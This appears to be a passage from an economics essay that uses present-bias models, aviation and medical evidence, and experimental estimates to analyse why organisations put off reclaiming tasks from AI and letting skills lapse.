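Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, calls such patterns "perhaps unconvincing". The paper's example is a job that costs 1 and brings a benefit of 5 one period later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5. Doing it now is worth 1, doing it next period is worth 1.2, and doing it in two periods is worth 0.96. By backward reasoning, a sophisticate might do the job today only because they expect that they would otherwise wait exactly two periods. Asheim instead looks for a strategy that is the same in every period, and finds that the sophisticate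 does the job with probability one half each time. Waiting then has an expected value of 1, the same as acting, so the sophisticate is indifferent.

In the weekly example with a constant cost of 10, this approach gives a 20% chance of reclaiming each week and an average delay of four weeks. With a constant cost of 50, the chance falls to 1.3% a week and the average delay rises to about 76 weeks. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention this kind of equilibrium and say that it does not cause severe harm. That is true by their measure, but a firm that goes nearly a year and a half without the ability to do a critical task might consider the harm severe.

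### How much a sophisticate can lose

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove a more general result for jobs with any number of steps and routes. A sophisticate who has to finish the job incurs at most 1/β times the cost of the least costly route, or at most 43% extra when β = 0.7. A naif's cost has no such limit and can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The result assumes δ = 1.

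The proof works backwards. Multiplying today's cost by 1/β and counting later costs in full leads to the same choices as giving later costs a weight of β. Suppose the limit already holds from every later point in the job. If the sophisticate takes the first step of the least costly route, that step seems 1/β times as costly as it is, and the rest of the job will cost at most 1/β times the lowest possible remaining cost. This option therefore seems at most 1/β times as costly as the whole least costly route. The sophisticate's actual choice must seem no more costly than this option, and its true cost is no higher than its apparent cost, so the limit holds from this point too.

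No tighter limit is possible. A sophisticated principal with β = 0.7 puts off a job that costs 1 today and 1.42 tomorrow, because 0.7 × 1.42 is just below 1.

People who are free to abandon a job need a reward for finishing it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a reward of 1/β times the lowest cost of finishing is always enough for a sophisticate. They also show that a sophisticate never starts a job and then abandons it, whereas a naif sometimes does. The cut-off in the weekly example follows the same rule, since 99 is 1/0.7 times 69.3.

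Raising the reward doesn't always make a sophisticate more likely to do a job. In one of their examples, with β = 1/2, the first step costs 3, and finishing then costs 3 straight away or 5 after a delay. A sophisticate does the job for a reward of 9 or 11, but not for 10. With a reward of 9, the third self wouldn't finish at a cost of 5, so the second self has to finish at 3. A reward of 10 makes the late finish just acceptable, so the second self would delay. The first self foresees a total cost of 8 instead of 6 and doesn't start. A modest rise in the value of a task could similarly discourage a principal from taking it back, by making a late and more costly recovery seem tolerable.

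Foresight can also leave a sophisticate worse off than a naif. Suppose that, with β = 1/2, a person can either retrain for ten hours today and then take a test, or take a 21.8-hour course later. The test takes one hour tomorrow or 1.9 hours the day after. The naif starts retraining today, puts off the test and spends 11.9 hours in total. The sophisticate foresees putting off the test, which makes retraining today seem slightly worse than the course, and so chooses the course and spends 21.8 hours. The example follows a construction by Kleinberg and colleagues. It works only if the course takes between 21 and 21.9 hours, so such reversals are probably uncommon.

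Principals may also misjudge their own bias, which is a more practical worry. Kleinberg and colleagues find that when people overestimate their bias, their total cost is at most 1/β times the minimum, where β is the value they expect. A principal with a true β of 0.7 who expects 0.6 therefore incurs at most 67% extra cost. People who underestimate their bias can do as badly as full naifs in the worst case. A principal who is unsure of their own β is therefore safer underestimating it, although the evidence that Kleinberg and colleagues cite suggests most people overestimate it.

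### Deciding whether to delegate at all

A principal who knows they won't take a task back can refuse to hand it over. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a similar point about addictive goods. Someone who would be best off consuming a little may consume nothing, because they know they wouldn't stop there.

An invented ten-week project uses the same β and δ as the weekly example. Keeping the task with human staff has a long-run value of 99. Giving it to an AI for the project would bring a gain after the project ends, with a present value of 90 before adjusting for present bias. The staff would move to other work, and taking the task back at the end would cost 75.

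The time-consistent principal delegates the task and reclaims it after ten weeks, for a total value of 111.7. The naif expects to do the same. But when the time comes, reclaiming the task costs 75 and the naif values the benefits at only 69.3, so they never reclaim it and end up with 90. The sophisticate predicts this. After weighting by β, they value delegating at 63 and keeping the task at 69.3, so they refuse to delegate. They end up with 99, which is more than the naif gets but less than the best plan's 111.7.

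The refusal depends on when the gain arrives. If the 90 came immediately, the sophisticate would give it full weight, delegate the task knowing they would never take it back, and end up with the same 90 as the naif. That dependence makes the refusal less reassuring for AI, because much of what an assistant offers, such as a finished draft or a free afternoon, arrives the same day.

When the reward is immediate, foresight may even speed up the decision to delegate. O'Donoghue and Rabin reverse the story of the four Saturdays by giving someone a coupon for one of the four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. An unbiased person waits for the best one. A naif with β = 1/2 also plans to wait, but gives in on the third Saturday. A sophisticate sees the worst film on the first Saturday. They know they would give in on the third, which leaves little reason to wait on the second, and so little reason to wait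 on the first. A trainee who would do best to learn a job before giving it to an AI could similarly reason that if they are going to hand it over next month anyway, they may as well do it today.

A principal who foresees the loss of skill may not foresee their own later choices, and neither kind of foresight guarantees that they will refuse to use the AI. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who sets how much a worker uses AI, trading productivity now against the erosion of the worker's skill. Even a decision-maker who fully anticipates the erosion may adopt the AI.

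In the models so far, a principal who turns an AI down is no worse off than if it did not exist. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, drop this assumption. Their junior researcher can do a short project that pays now or a long one that pays more later, with or without AI, and learns only by working without it. Resisting an immediate payoff takes effort, which costs:

α · (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of the chosen action)²

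α (alpha) measures how hard the researcher finds self-control. Suppose α = 1 and an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI. A successful short project is worth 1 now, and a successful long one is worth the equivalent of 2 later. Before the AI exists, the long project done alone is worth 0.8 − 0.4² = 0.64, and the short one 0.4. Once the AI is available, the long project done alone is worth only 0.16 and the short one 0.24, because the researcher has a larger immediate reward to resist. A sufficiently patient researcher still refuses the AI in order to learn, but switches to the short project and is worse off while learning.

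In the same model, AI can also have the opposite effect on skill, by making it less attractive to stay unskilled, so that a researcher who would otherwise have done so decides to learn. Fudenberg and Levine point out that this researcher is still worse off than before the AI arrived. They also note that the β–δ model cannot produce these effects. If resisting temptation takes effort each time, a policy of working without AI while it is one click away takes more effort than the earlier ten-week example suggests.

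### Neglecting a skill one expects never to use

Practising a skill or attending a refresher is partly an investment in reclaiming the task later, so it has little value if nobody will reclaim it. Suppose the principal will soon have a chance to reclaim a task at a cost of 80, and a refresher today, at a cost of 5, would lower that to 72. Leaving ordinary discounting aside, the naif values the saving of 8 at 5.6 and takes the refresher, but then doesn't reclaim the task. The sophisticate skips the refresher, knowing that 72 is still above the cut-off and that they wouldn't reclaim the task.

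If the same refresher lowered the cost to 65, the sophisticate would invest in it, because the later self would then reclaim the task. A sophisticate therefore invests in a skill when doing so changes what a later self will do, or when the practice is useful for something else, such as checking the AI's work. A manager who cancels training because it meets neither condition would look complacent, like AccComp's managers, even after considering the decision carefully.

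A more reliable AI makes neglect more likely. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats a worker's engagement with a task as an investment that reduces output now and raises skill later. That skill is needed less often when the AI rarely fails. In the weekly example, an AI that failed half as often would halve b, and the last week in which any self would reclaim the task would be week 62 instead of week 97. A principal in week 0 would also accept a delay of seven weeks instead of three.

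### Trusting later selves

The sophisticate in week 0 waits because they trust their week 2 self to act. If that self doesn't act, the next one expected to is in week 7, and waiting that long is worth 57.1, less than the 59.3 from acting at once. The sophisticate should wait only if they are at least 60% sure that their week 2 self will act. If they are less sure, they reclaim the task immediately, so a little distrust improves the result.

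The model excludes such distrust. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that people expect their later selves to hold the same beliefs about the bias as they do now. The paper's reasoning is that otherwise people would be predicting that they will forget something they currently know. But people do forget their resolutions, or decide that this week is an exception. A principal who expected to become naive again next week would expect endless delay from then on, and so in week 0 would take the task back immediately. At a cost of 80, this expectation would change nothing, because nobody would act anyway.

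Trust in later selves also matters late in the example. The prediction that nobody acts after week 97 holds only if each self from week 98 on expects all later selves to leave the task alone. With no final date, another set of beliefs is also consistent. A self could pay 1,000 to reclaim a task worth 99 because it fears that a later self would otherwise pay about 2,000 in 35 weeks' time, and that later self could have the same fear. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by interpreting their strategies as those of a long but finite horizon, where the last self would leave the task alone.

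Overconfidence in one's later selves is the more realistic danger. Asheim describes a partly naive person who sees some chance that today's preferences will govern next period's choice, so that today's plan will hold. In the example of the job that costs 1, a person who puts this chance at one half or more always postpones. A lower estimate has a smaller effect, whereas in O'Donoghue and Rabin's version a slight error about β can cause endless delay. Asheim's person also has less reason to learn from experience, because they never thought the plan was certain to hold and can put each week's failure down to bad luck.

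## Relearning in stages and practising to keep a skill

In the examples so far, a principal could take a task back in a single week. Real teams usually need several steps, such as updating their manuals, retraining and then doing the job unaided, and they can stop after any of them. They can also practise while the AI does the work, so they have less to relearn.

### Starting and never finishing

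O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2008, study a job with two stages. Each stage has a cost that falls in the week the person does it, and the benefit begins only after both. A naif expects to go straight on from one stage to the next, so putting off either of them seems to delay the benefit by just one week. If δ is so close to 1 that ordinary impatience hardly matters, the naif does a stage today when:

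cost of the stage < βb / (1 − β)

With β = 0.7 and a benefit b of 1 a week, the limit is 2.33 weeks of benefit. This limit applies to each stage separately, no matter how valuable the whole job is.

Suppose an accounting team has to rewrite its manuals, at a cost of 2, and then work for three months without its AI, at a cost of 8. Most of the second cost comes at the start, because the firm has to turn away new clients before it can begin. Rewriting the manuals costs 2 today and seems to cost 0.7 × (2 + 1) = 2.1 next week, including the lost week of benefit, so a naive team does it today. Starting the three months without AI costs 8 today but seems to cost only 0.7 × (8 + 1) = 6.3 next week, so the team waits, and it makes the same choice every week after that.

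| Costs in order | Time-consistent team | Naive team | Naive team spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 8 | finishes | stops after the manuals | 2 |
| 8, then 2 | finishes | never starts | 0 |
| 5, then 5 | finishes | never starts | 0 |
| 2, five times | finishes | finishes | 10 |

The total effort is 10 in every row. A time-consistent team finishes however the effort is divided, and so does a sophisticated one, after a delay of at most a few weeks. Whether a naive team finishes depends only on the hardest step. A team that keeps putting that step off wastes no effort if it comes first, but may do nearly all the work for nothing if it comes last. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the extreme example of a project that takes 1,000 days at an effort of 8 per day and one final day at 16. A naive person might put in the 1,000 days and never do the last one.

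A team that plans its own work will tend to choose the worst order. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to put in 12 hours over two days and can work at most eight hours a day. They plan four hours for the first day and eight for the second, because present bias makes them want to put off as much as possible. A naif, who doesn't foresee this bias, is more likely to start a project when free to choose the schedule, but less likely to finish it. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might do better to impose a schedule, even one that doesn't suit every employee, though they present this as a literal reading of a simple model. The order is often easier to change than it looks. For example, AccComp's accountants wrote their manuals while doing the work, not beforehand.

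Partly foreseeing the bias can make matters worse. Suppose writing the manuals takes 4.5 units of effort instead of 2, so that a full naif never starts. A partial naif who expects a β of 0.8 correctly predicts that they will put the manuals off for a week at most, and therefore writes them. They are then willing to delay the hard months by three weeks but expect to accept only a shorter delay later, so they keep postponing. They end up worse off than the full naif because they wrote the manuals and gained nothing from them.

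Having many tasks to take back reduces procrastination, up to a point. Suppose a firm has ten tasks, each with stages costing 2 and 8, and can complete one stage a week. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's formulas, a naive firm writes manuals for all ten but takes back only seven. While many tasks remain, a week's delay holds up all of them, which costs more than postponing one hard stage seems to save. Once only three remain, delay costs less than it seems to save, so the firm leaves them unfinished.

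### When the early work goes out of date

A pause can also undo a team's earlier work. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a version in which a person must redo all of the first stage unless the second follows immediately. This gives a naif a stronger reason to finish. If the accounting team doesn't begin the hard months this week, it will have to rewrite the manuals next week and begin the week after. The burden of waiting then seems to be 0.7 × (8 + 2 + 2) = 8.4, more than the 8 for beginning today, so the team finishes.

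If the hard months cost 10, however, the team puts them off because waiting seems to cost 9.8. It then rewrites the manuals, which still seems worthwhile because it expects to use them the following week, and puts off the hard months again. In a year it spends 52 on manuals, more than four times the whole project's cost of 12. The naif never expects to pause, so the risk of losing the work does not discourage them from starting.

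Most manuals go out of date much more slowly. If they become outdated evenly over a year, a week's pause adds only about 0.04 to the cost of updating them, far too little to make the team begin the hard months. A conscientious team might update its manuals every year for a decade without anyone using them to do a tax report. Retraining courses have the same weakness if no unaided work follows, because the new skill fades within months.

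### Practice as upkeep

A team that still knows a task can keep the reclaiming cost from rising by practising regularly. Suppose the team needs one practice day each quarter to stay ready for the rest of that quarter, and readiness is again worth 1 a week. If the day costs 2, the naif holds it in the first week, for the same reason they write the manuals. If it costs 3, holding it next week seems to cost only 0.7 × (3 + 1) = 2.8, so the naif waits. They wait again each week until too little of the quarter remains for the day to be worth holding. They intend to hold the next quarter's practice day, but the same thing happens. They give up readiness worth nearly 50 a year to avoid practice that would cost 12 a year.

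| Principal | Practice day costing 2 each quarter | Practice day costing 3 each quarter | Relearning once at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | on time | on time | at once |
| Sophisticated | on time | a week late | up to four weeks late |
| Naive | on time | never | never |

Over two years, the easier practice days take 16 units of effort in total, more than relearning the task once. They are still better for a naif, who will do them but will never get round to relearning the task. A time-consistent principal might do better to let the skill lapse if the AI's failures came with enough warning to relearn the task in time, but few failures do.

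Splitting a practice day into shorter sessions helps only if a session brings enough benefit relative to its cost. Suppose the firm splits the day that costs 3 into three sessions that cost 1 each. If each session brings a third of the readiness, the naif compares 1 today with 0.7 × (1 + 0.33) = 0.93 next week and skips it, because cost and benefit have shrunk in proportion. If the first session brings half of the readiness, waiting seems to cost 0.7 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.05, and the naif attends. With β = 0.7, the naif attends only if a session's weekly benefit is at least 43% of its cost.

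Splitting the relearning project into five equal steps worked because skipping any step delayed the final result. Regular practice has no final result and continues after a missed session, so each session has to be worth attending for its own sake. A naif may also skip a modest session because a more thorough one is planned for the autumn. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this mechanism in *Choice and Procrastination*.

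### What aviation requires of pilots

Airline regulators have tried both compulsory and voluntary practice. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly. A pilot who has not done so must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach down to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can also require other manoeuvres.

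This rule leaves pilots little room to procrastinate, because it sets a date, and a pilot who misses it cannot work until they pass a harder exercise. It also makes practice easier, because takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls these simulator sessions a "routine chore" for relief pilots on international flights, and says many domestic pilots needed them during the pandemic.

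But the rule covers very few of the skills a pilot needs, and its minimum is low. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study made about seven landings in 90 days, more than twice the American minimum of three, and long-haul pilots still flew less precisely than short-haul ones. Three landings are therefore probably too few to keep hand-flying precise.

For the rest of the flight, the regulator has relied mainly on encouragement. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that an analysis of flight data had found more errors in manual handling. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low.

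Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general examined the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). Auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Two of them discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which its senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator.

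The FAA did not know whether its alert had led to more manual flying, because it had not checked. Its senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data to confirm this. The inspector general asked for standards for judging whether pilots got enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and pointed to a 2013 rule that added manual manoeuvres to simulator training, including hand-flown departures and arrivals. Airlines did not have to comply with the rule until 2019. The inspector general also objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the additions would be enough.

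One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. This is sensible, but it means that pilots can be certified in a skill without having to use it.

Practice may also fail to preserve a skill if it leaves out the difficult part. The inspector general cites Gillen's simulator study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, their average scores with only basic instruments ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Pilots who fly by hand while a display shows them which way to steer get little practice at working that out for themselves. An accountant who prepares a report by hand from figures that the AI has already sorted may likewise get little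 practice at sorting them.

The FAA's later advice is more detailed but no more binding. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. It leaves the decision on each flight to the captain, who should consider factors such as the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have a scientific basis. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, repeats this advice. It also notes that pilots on average still fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually just takeoff and landing.

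This approach relies on pilots' judgement at the point where a naive pilot is most likely to put practice off. A pilot can nearly always find a reason to wait for the next flight, and many of these reasons are good, since no captain should practise in heavy traffic at the end of a long night. A quota would make pilots practise, but the FAA's objection to an arbitrary one is reasonable. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that more landings help but don't show how many are enough, and nobody has a figure for navigating a whole flight unaided either. A quota based on a guess could take a great deal of effort and still miss the skills that fade fastest.

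### Working without AI in medicine

Doctors have begun to propose similar practice. After the Polish colonoscopy study, Omer Ahmad of University College London recommended regular sessions without AI and better studies of how doctors behave with and without it, The Decoder reports. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by doctors and aviation specialists, goes further. It proposes a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians and "manual proficiency quotas" of cases done without AI. It also suggests unannounced breaks from AI to test whether staff can work safely without it.

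Ong and colleagues present these ideas as lessons from aviation, but the FAA has twice advised airlines against quotas that lack scientific support. The strongest argument Ong and colleagues give for having doctors handle some cases without AI is that hospitals can then measure any loss of skill. A hospital that records only how well its doctors do with AI may not notice that they are getting worse without it.

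The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has been more cautious. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues list six statements agreed by the society's experts, none of which requires practice without AI. The experts call for basic competence before a doctor starts using AI, training not to rely on it exclusively, and monitoring of results such as detection rates before, during and after its introduction. The society based the statements on expert opinion because it found no prospective studies to draw on.

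The Polish study doesn't show that unaided practice works either. Once the centres had the AI, they used it only in some examinations, chosen at random, according to Healthcare in Europe. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors performed 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 648 (about 34 each) in the three months after. Their unaided practice fell by less than a fifth, yet their detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points. If the AI caused the decline, a substantial amount of unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors who have lost the habit of searching might need a different kind of practice rather than more unaided examinations.

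Shen and Tamkin's experiment offers only indirect evidence about how often experienced programmers need to work unaided to keep what they know, because it tested how well programmers learn something new.

The main objection to AI-free practice is that it can leave someone worse off. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* notes that AI can raise detection rates, so a patient whose doctor is practising without it may get a worse examination. Suppose that AI raises detection by five percentage points and that doctors do one examination in ten without it. Among 1,000 patients, they will then miss growths in about five patients that they would have found with the AI. Suppose also that this practice fully prevents a fall of six points in their unaided detection rate. It will help more patients than it harms only if the AI is unexpectedly unavailable in more than about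 8% of examinations. These figures are invented, apart from the six points, and they leave out any growths that a doctor in good practice would spot and the AI would miss. But they show that when the AI is reliable, it is hard to justify practising on real patients solely to prepare for breakdowns.

Practice does not have to make care worse, however. Pilots can use simulators, and Ong and colleagues propose simulations for doctors in which the AI fails. Cancer specialists interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested that younger doctors redo the AI's work. The patient then still benefits from the AI, and comparing the two results may reveal errors by the doctor or the AI. An accounting firm could likewise have staff prepare one tax report in ten by hand and check it against the AI's version before sending anything to the client.

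This protects the client but still takes up staff time. The firm in the earlier insurance example gained €3,000 a month from a reserve that cost €60,000 to build. If ten accountants each practise for half a day a month, at €400 per working day, the practice costs €2,000 a month. That reduces the monthly gain to €1,000, so the reserve takes 60 months to pay for itself instead of 20.

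## Telling procrastination from good reasons not to reclaim

A firm may reasonably leave a task with its AI if it would need 60 months to recover the cost of keeping its staff in practice. A naive principal also leaves the task with the AI, but plans every week to take it back. After a year, an observer who sees only that the AI is still doing the work cannot tell whether either has procrastinated. Whether procrastination is a likely explanation depends partly on how strong present bias is in real people, and the examples so far have mostly assumed a β of 0.7.

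### Measuring present bias with tedious work

Economists long estimated present bias by offering people a choice between money now and more money later. Such choices are hard to interpret, because people can save money they get early or borrow against money they will get later. Choices about when to do tedious work avoid this problem, because nobody can save or borrow an hour of work, and people feel the effort when they do it.

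Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, ran a seven-week experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in the game Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In the first week they divided the work between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates, so that a task done early might save them half a task later, or one and a half. In the second week they made the same choices again, this time between working that day and working in the third week. They then had to carry out one of their choices, picked at random. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so working early did not bring the money any sooner.

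The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when it was a week away, and 24.1 when it arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89 for effort from this 9% drop. For money, β was between 0.97 and 0.99, which is close to no bias.

Later researchers let people choose how much to work at different wages, and also asked them to predict their own choices. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, found that 100 participants wanted to do 10% to 12% fewer tasks if the work was immediate. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, had people press a key whenever an asterisk appeared on a screen. The 198 who finished the four weeks chose 30.0 one-minute rounds on average when they decided in advance, and 26.5 when they had to start straight away. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026),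 in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a three-day version online and compared their results with the earlier ones:

| Experiment | Length | β for effort | β that people expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | seven weeks | 0.89 | not measured |
| Augenblick and Rabin | seven weeks | 0.81 to 0.84 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Fedyk | four weeks | 0.82 to 0.86 | 1.03 to 1.05 |
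| Cerrone and colleagues | three days | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

A 2021 meta-analysis by Imai and others of 31 studies in which people divided money or work between two dates is consistent with this. According to Cerrone and colleagues, it found significant present bias for effort but not for money. Economists still argue about the result for money. *How Soon Is Now* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2017) suggests that some experimenters may have missed the bias because even their earliest payment came after a short delay. But Augenblick and colleagues paid cash on the spot and still found very little present bias. If Augenblick and colleagues are right, a principal who can pay for a course out of a budget may be less tempted to delay than one who has to sit through it.

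People also vary widely around these averages, so we can't assume that a particular manager has a β of 0.8. In the Berkeley experiment, 56% of participants were biased towards the present in their choices about work, but 29% leaned the other way and took on more work when the day came.

### What people expect of themselves and of others

Augenblick and Rabin's participants expected their β to be about 1, which means they were almost fully naive about their bias. An earlier version of the paper estimated that people foresaw 9% to 18% of it. Participants also wanted to do 4% to 12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked before. A team that plans its retraining at the end of an exhausting quarter may likewise plan too little.

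Cerrone and colleagues found more foresight. Their estimates imply that people foresaw about 60% of their bias, but the margin of error includes no foresight at all, and a calculation by Augenblick and Rabin's method gave only 26%. Cerrone and colleagues also point out that their participants had to predict only a day or two ahead, which is probably easier than predicting a week ahead. The longer experiments seem a better guide for someone making plans for next month. Even 60% foresight may not prevent long delays, since a principal who foresees five-sixths of their bias can still put a job off forever.

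People predict others' procrastination better than their own. Fedyk surveyed 57 accounting students who had to choose a company to analyse and email the choice to their instructor by 2 April. On average, they expected to send it 22 days before the deadline and their classmates to send theirs 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days, and about a quarter of the students were late. The survey cannot separate present bias from other kinds of overconfidence, such as expecting to be less busy than usual in March. In the laboratory, where the work and wages were fixed, participants again foresaw almost none of their own present bias but expected some in others. A department head may therefore correctly predict that another department will never get round to retraining, yet wrongly expect their own to do it.

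### From an hour's work to months of it

These experiments showed that people give extra weight to today's effort, which is the model's premise, but the tasks were unlike retraining a team. A day's work lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, whereas retraining can take months, its cost rises while people wait, and its benefit is uncertain. Participants also couldn't postpone the work indefinitely, because the experimenters fixed the dates, so the experiments don't show anyone putting a job off for a year.

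Whether the measured bias is large enough to cause endless delay depends on the task. In the weekly example, reclaiming the task costs 10 weeks of benefit, and that cost grows by 2% a week. A naif with a β above about 0.90 takes the task back at once, while one with a lower β keeps waiting. The Berkeley estimate of 0.89 is so close to that threshold that its margin of error includes both outcomes. The other estimates are below the threshold, so a naif with any of those values would keep waiting. Faster growth in the cost would prompt action, but it would have to reach 12% a week at a β of 0.83 and 34% at 0.7.

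Laboratory estimates of present bias could be too low or too high for decisions about taking tasks back from AI. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made on the day had only a 9% chance of being the one that counted. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. A manager who decides to start retraining this morning is certain to face the effort, so the usual estimates may understate the temptation to wait. But if the effort of a long programme is spread evenly, present bias applies only to the small part that falls in the first day or week, and even a manager who doesn't foresee their own present bias may still start and carry on.

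### Other reasons a task stays with the AI

The simplest alternative to procrastination is that the AI does the task better or more cheaply and people have little to gain from being able to do it themselves. A principal who believes this has no plan to take the task back. They would change their mind if the AI became worse or more expensive, or if they learned they had overrated it. A sophisticated principal who has given up also has no plan, but still wishes someone would hold them to one.

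Waiting can also be valuable when it brings new information. Suppose that reclaiming a task costs 40 and the cost grows by 2% a week, with a benefit of 1 a week and a δ of 0.99 as before. In four weeks a regulator will decide whether to abolish the task, with even odds. Reclaiming it now is worth 11.5 to an unbiased principal, allowing for the chance that the benefits stop after the decision. Waiting is worth 26.8, because the principal then bears the cost only if the task survives. The cost rises by just 3.3 in the meantime, while waiting avoids a possible waste of 40. If the principal still does nothing once the news arrives, waiting for it no longer explains the delay. But a firm whose supplier brings out a new model every few months may always have more news to wait for.

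The principal may not have noticed that the skill is fading, as at AccComp. This explains the delay only if the principal is wrong about what people can do now, not just about how the cost will change. An unbiased principal who wrongly expected the cost to stay at 10 would still act immediately, because waiting a week would save 0.1 and lose almost a full week of benefit. A principal who believes that the team could take over tomorrow sees nothing to reclaim. *Times Are Changing* (2022) treats mistaken beliefs about how values change as separate from naivete about present bias, and examines how these beliefs can distort economists' estimates of people's time preferences.

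Another principal might know this week's growth rate but add the same amount each week instead of compounding. At 2% a week, a cost of 10 grows to 78.4 after two years, but someone who adds 0.2 each week expects 30.8. This error could mislead a principal who has a reason to wait two years, such as a contract they can't leave earlier. It does not explain week-by-week postponement, because a naif compares today's cost only with next week's, and both methods give the same result over a single week. If the cost levels off, adding overestimates it instead. The team of ten that forgets 5% a month needs 25 days to relearn its task after one month, so adding 25 days each month gives 300 days after a year, when the true figure is 230.

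Finally, people forget. A manager may mean to arrange retraining in the spring and not think of it again until the autumn. Heidhues and Strack (2021) leave forgetting out of their model in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, but they note that other researchers have found that reminders affect when people pay parking fines and whether they book a dental check-up.

| Why the task stays with the AI | The principal's plan | What would lead them to act |
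|---|---|---|
| Naive present bias | to do it very soon, renewed after every miss | a last chance |
| The AI does it better | none | a worse or more expensive AI |
| Waiting for news | to decide once the news arrives | the news |
| Unnoticed loss of skill | none, because the skill seems intact | a test without the AI |
| Underestimated growth | to do it at a later date | an accurate forecast of the cost |
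| Forgetting | one that has slipped their mind | a reminder |

Several of these can be true at once. A naif who puts off a job may then forget it, and a principal who has come to enjoy the AI's speed may not look very hard for signs that the team's skill is fading.

### Why the date of a decision is not enough

Heidhues and Strack prove that an observer cannot identify procrastination from the dates on which people act without further assumptions, because the cost of doing a job varies from day to day and the observer cannot see it. Finishing close to a deadline, which some researchers have treated as a sign of procrastination, is therefore not enough to show it.

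An invented example shows the difficulty. A team must relearn a task this week or next. In either week the cost is equally likely to be 2 or 10, depending on how busy everyone is, and δ is 1. An unbiased team expects an average cost of 6 next week, so it relearns the task now if the cost is 2 and waits if it is 10. A team with a β of 1/2 discounts that 6 to 3 but makes the same choices, so both teams act in the first week half the time.

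If the two possible costs were 4 and 8, the unbiased team would act now at a cost of 4, and the biased team would wait at either cost. An observer who knew the costs could tell the teams apart. But if the observer knew only that a team acts in the first week half the time, the team could be unbiased with costs of 4 and 8 or biased with costs of 2 and 10.

Heidhues and Strack show that this holds generally for a job with a deadline, if each period's cost is drawn from the same distribution. In their model, anyone who hasn't yet acted becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches, whether or not they are biased. Conversely, for any such rising pattern and practically any β and δ, some distribution of costs would produce that pattern, both for a sophisticate and for a full naif.

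A parking fine due in 30 days illustrates the result. One person has no present bias and the other has a β of 0.8. The biased person's costs are usually lower but more variable. Each has about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if the fine is still outstanding, and their chances of paying differ by at most half a percentage point on any day.

An economist can estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, but the assumption largely determines the answer. Heidhues and Strack consider a person who has five periods in which to act and no present bias, so the true β is 1. The economist has perfect data, including the true average and spread of the payoffs, and is wrong only about the shape of the distribution. The estimate of β is 0.82 assuming a normal distribution, 0.76 assuming a logistic one, and about 0.56 assuming an extreme-value one, a common choice in applied work.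 The wrong models fit the data so well that the economist would have trouble noticing the error.

Unlike paying a fine, reclaiming a task seldom has a deadline, and its cost tends to rise. The changing cost makes present bias even harder to identify, because once the observer allows the distribution of costs to change over time, any pattern of completion dates fits any degree of present bias (β). But a reclaimed task also brings benefits from the day the principal finishes reclaiming it, whereas paying a fine early brings none. Heidhues and Strack acknowledge that when a task has such benefits, a person's wish for an earlier deadline could reveal present bias.

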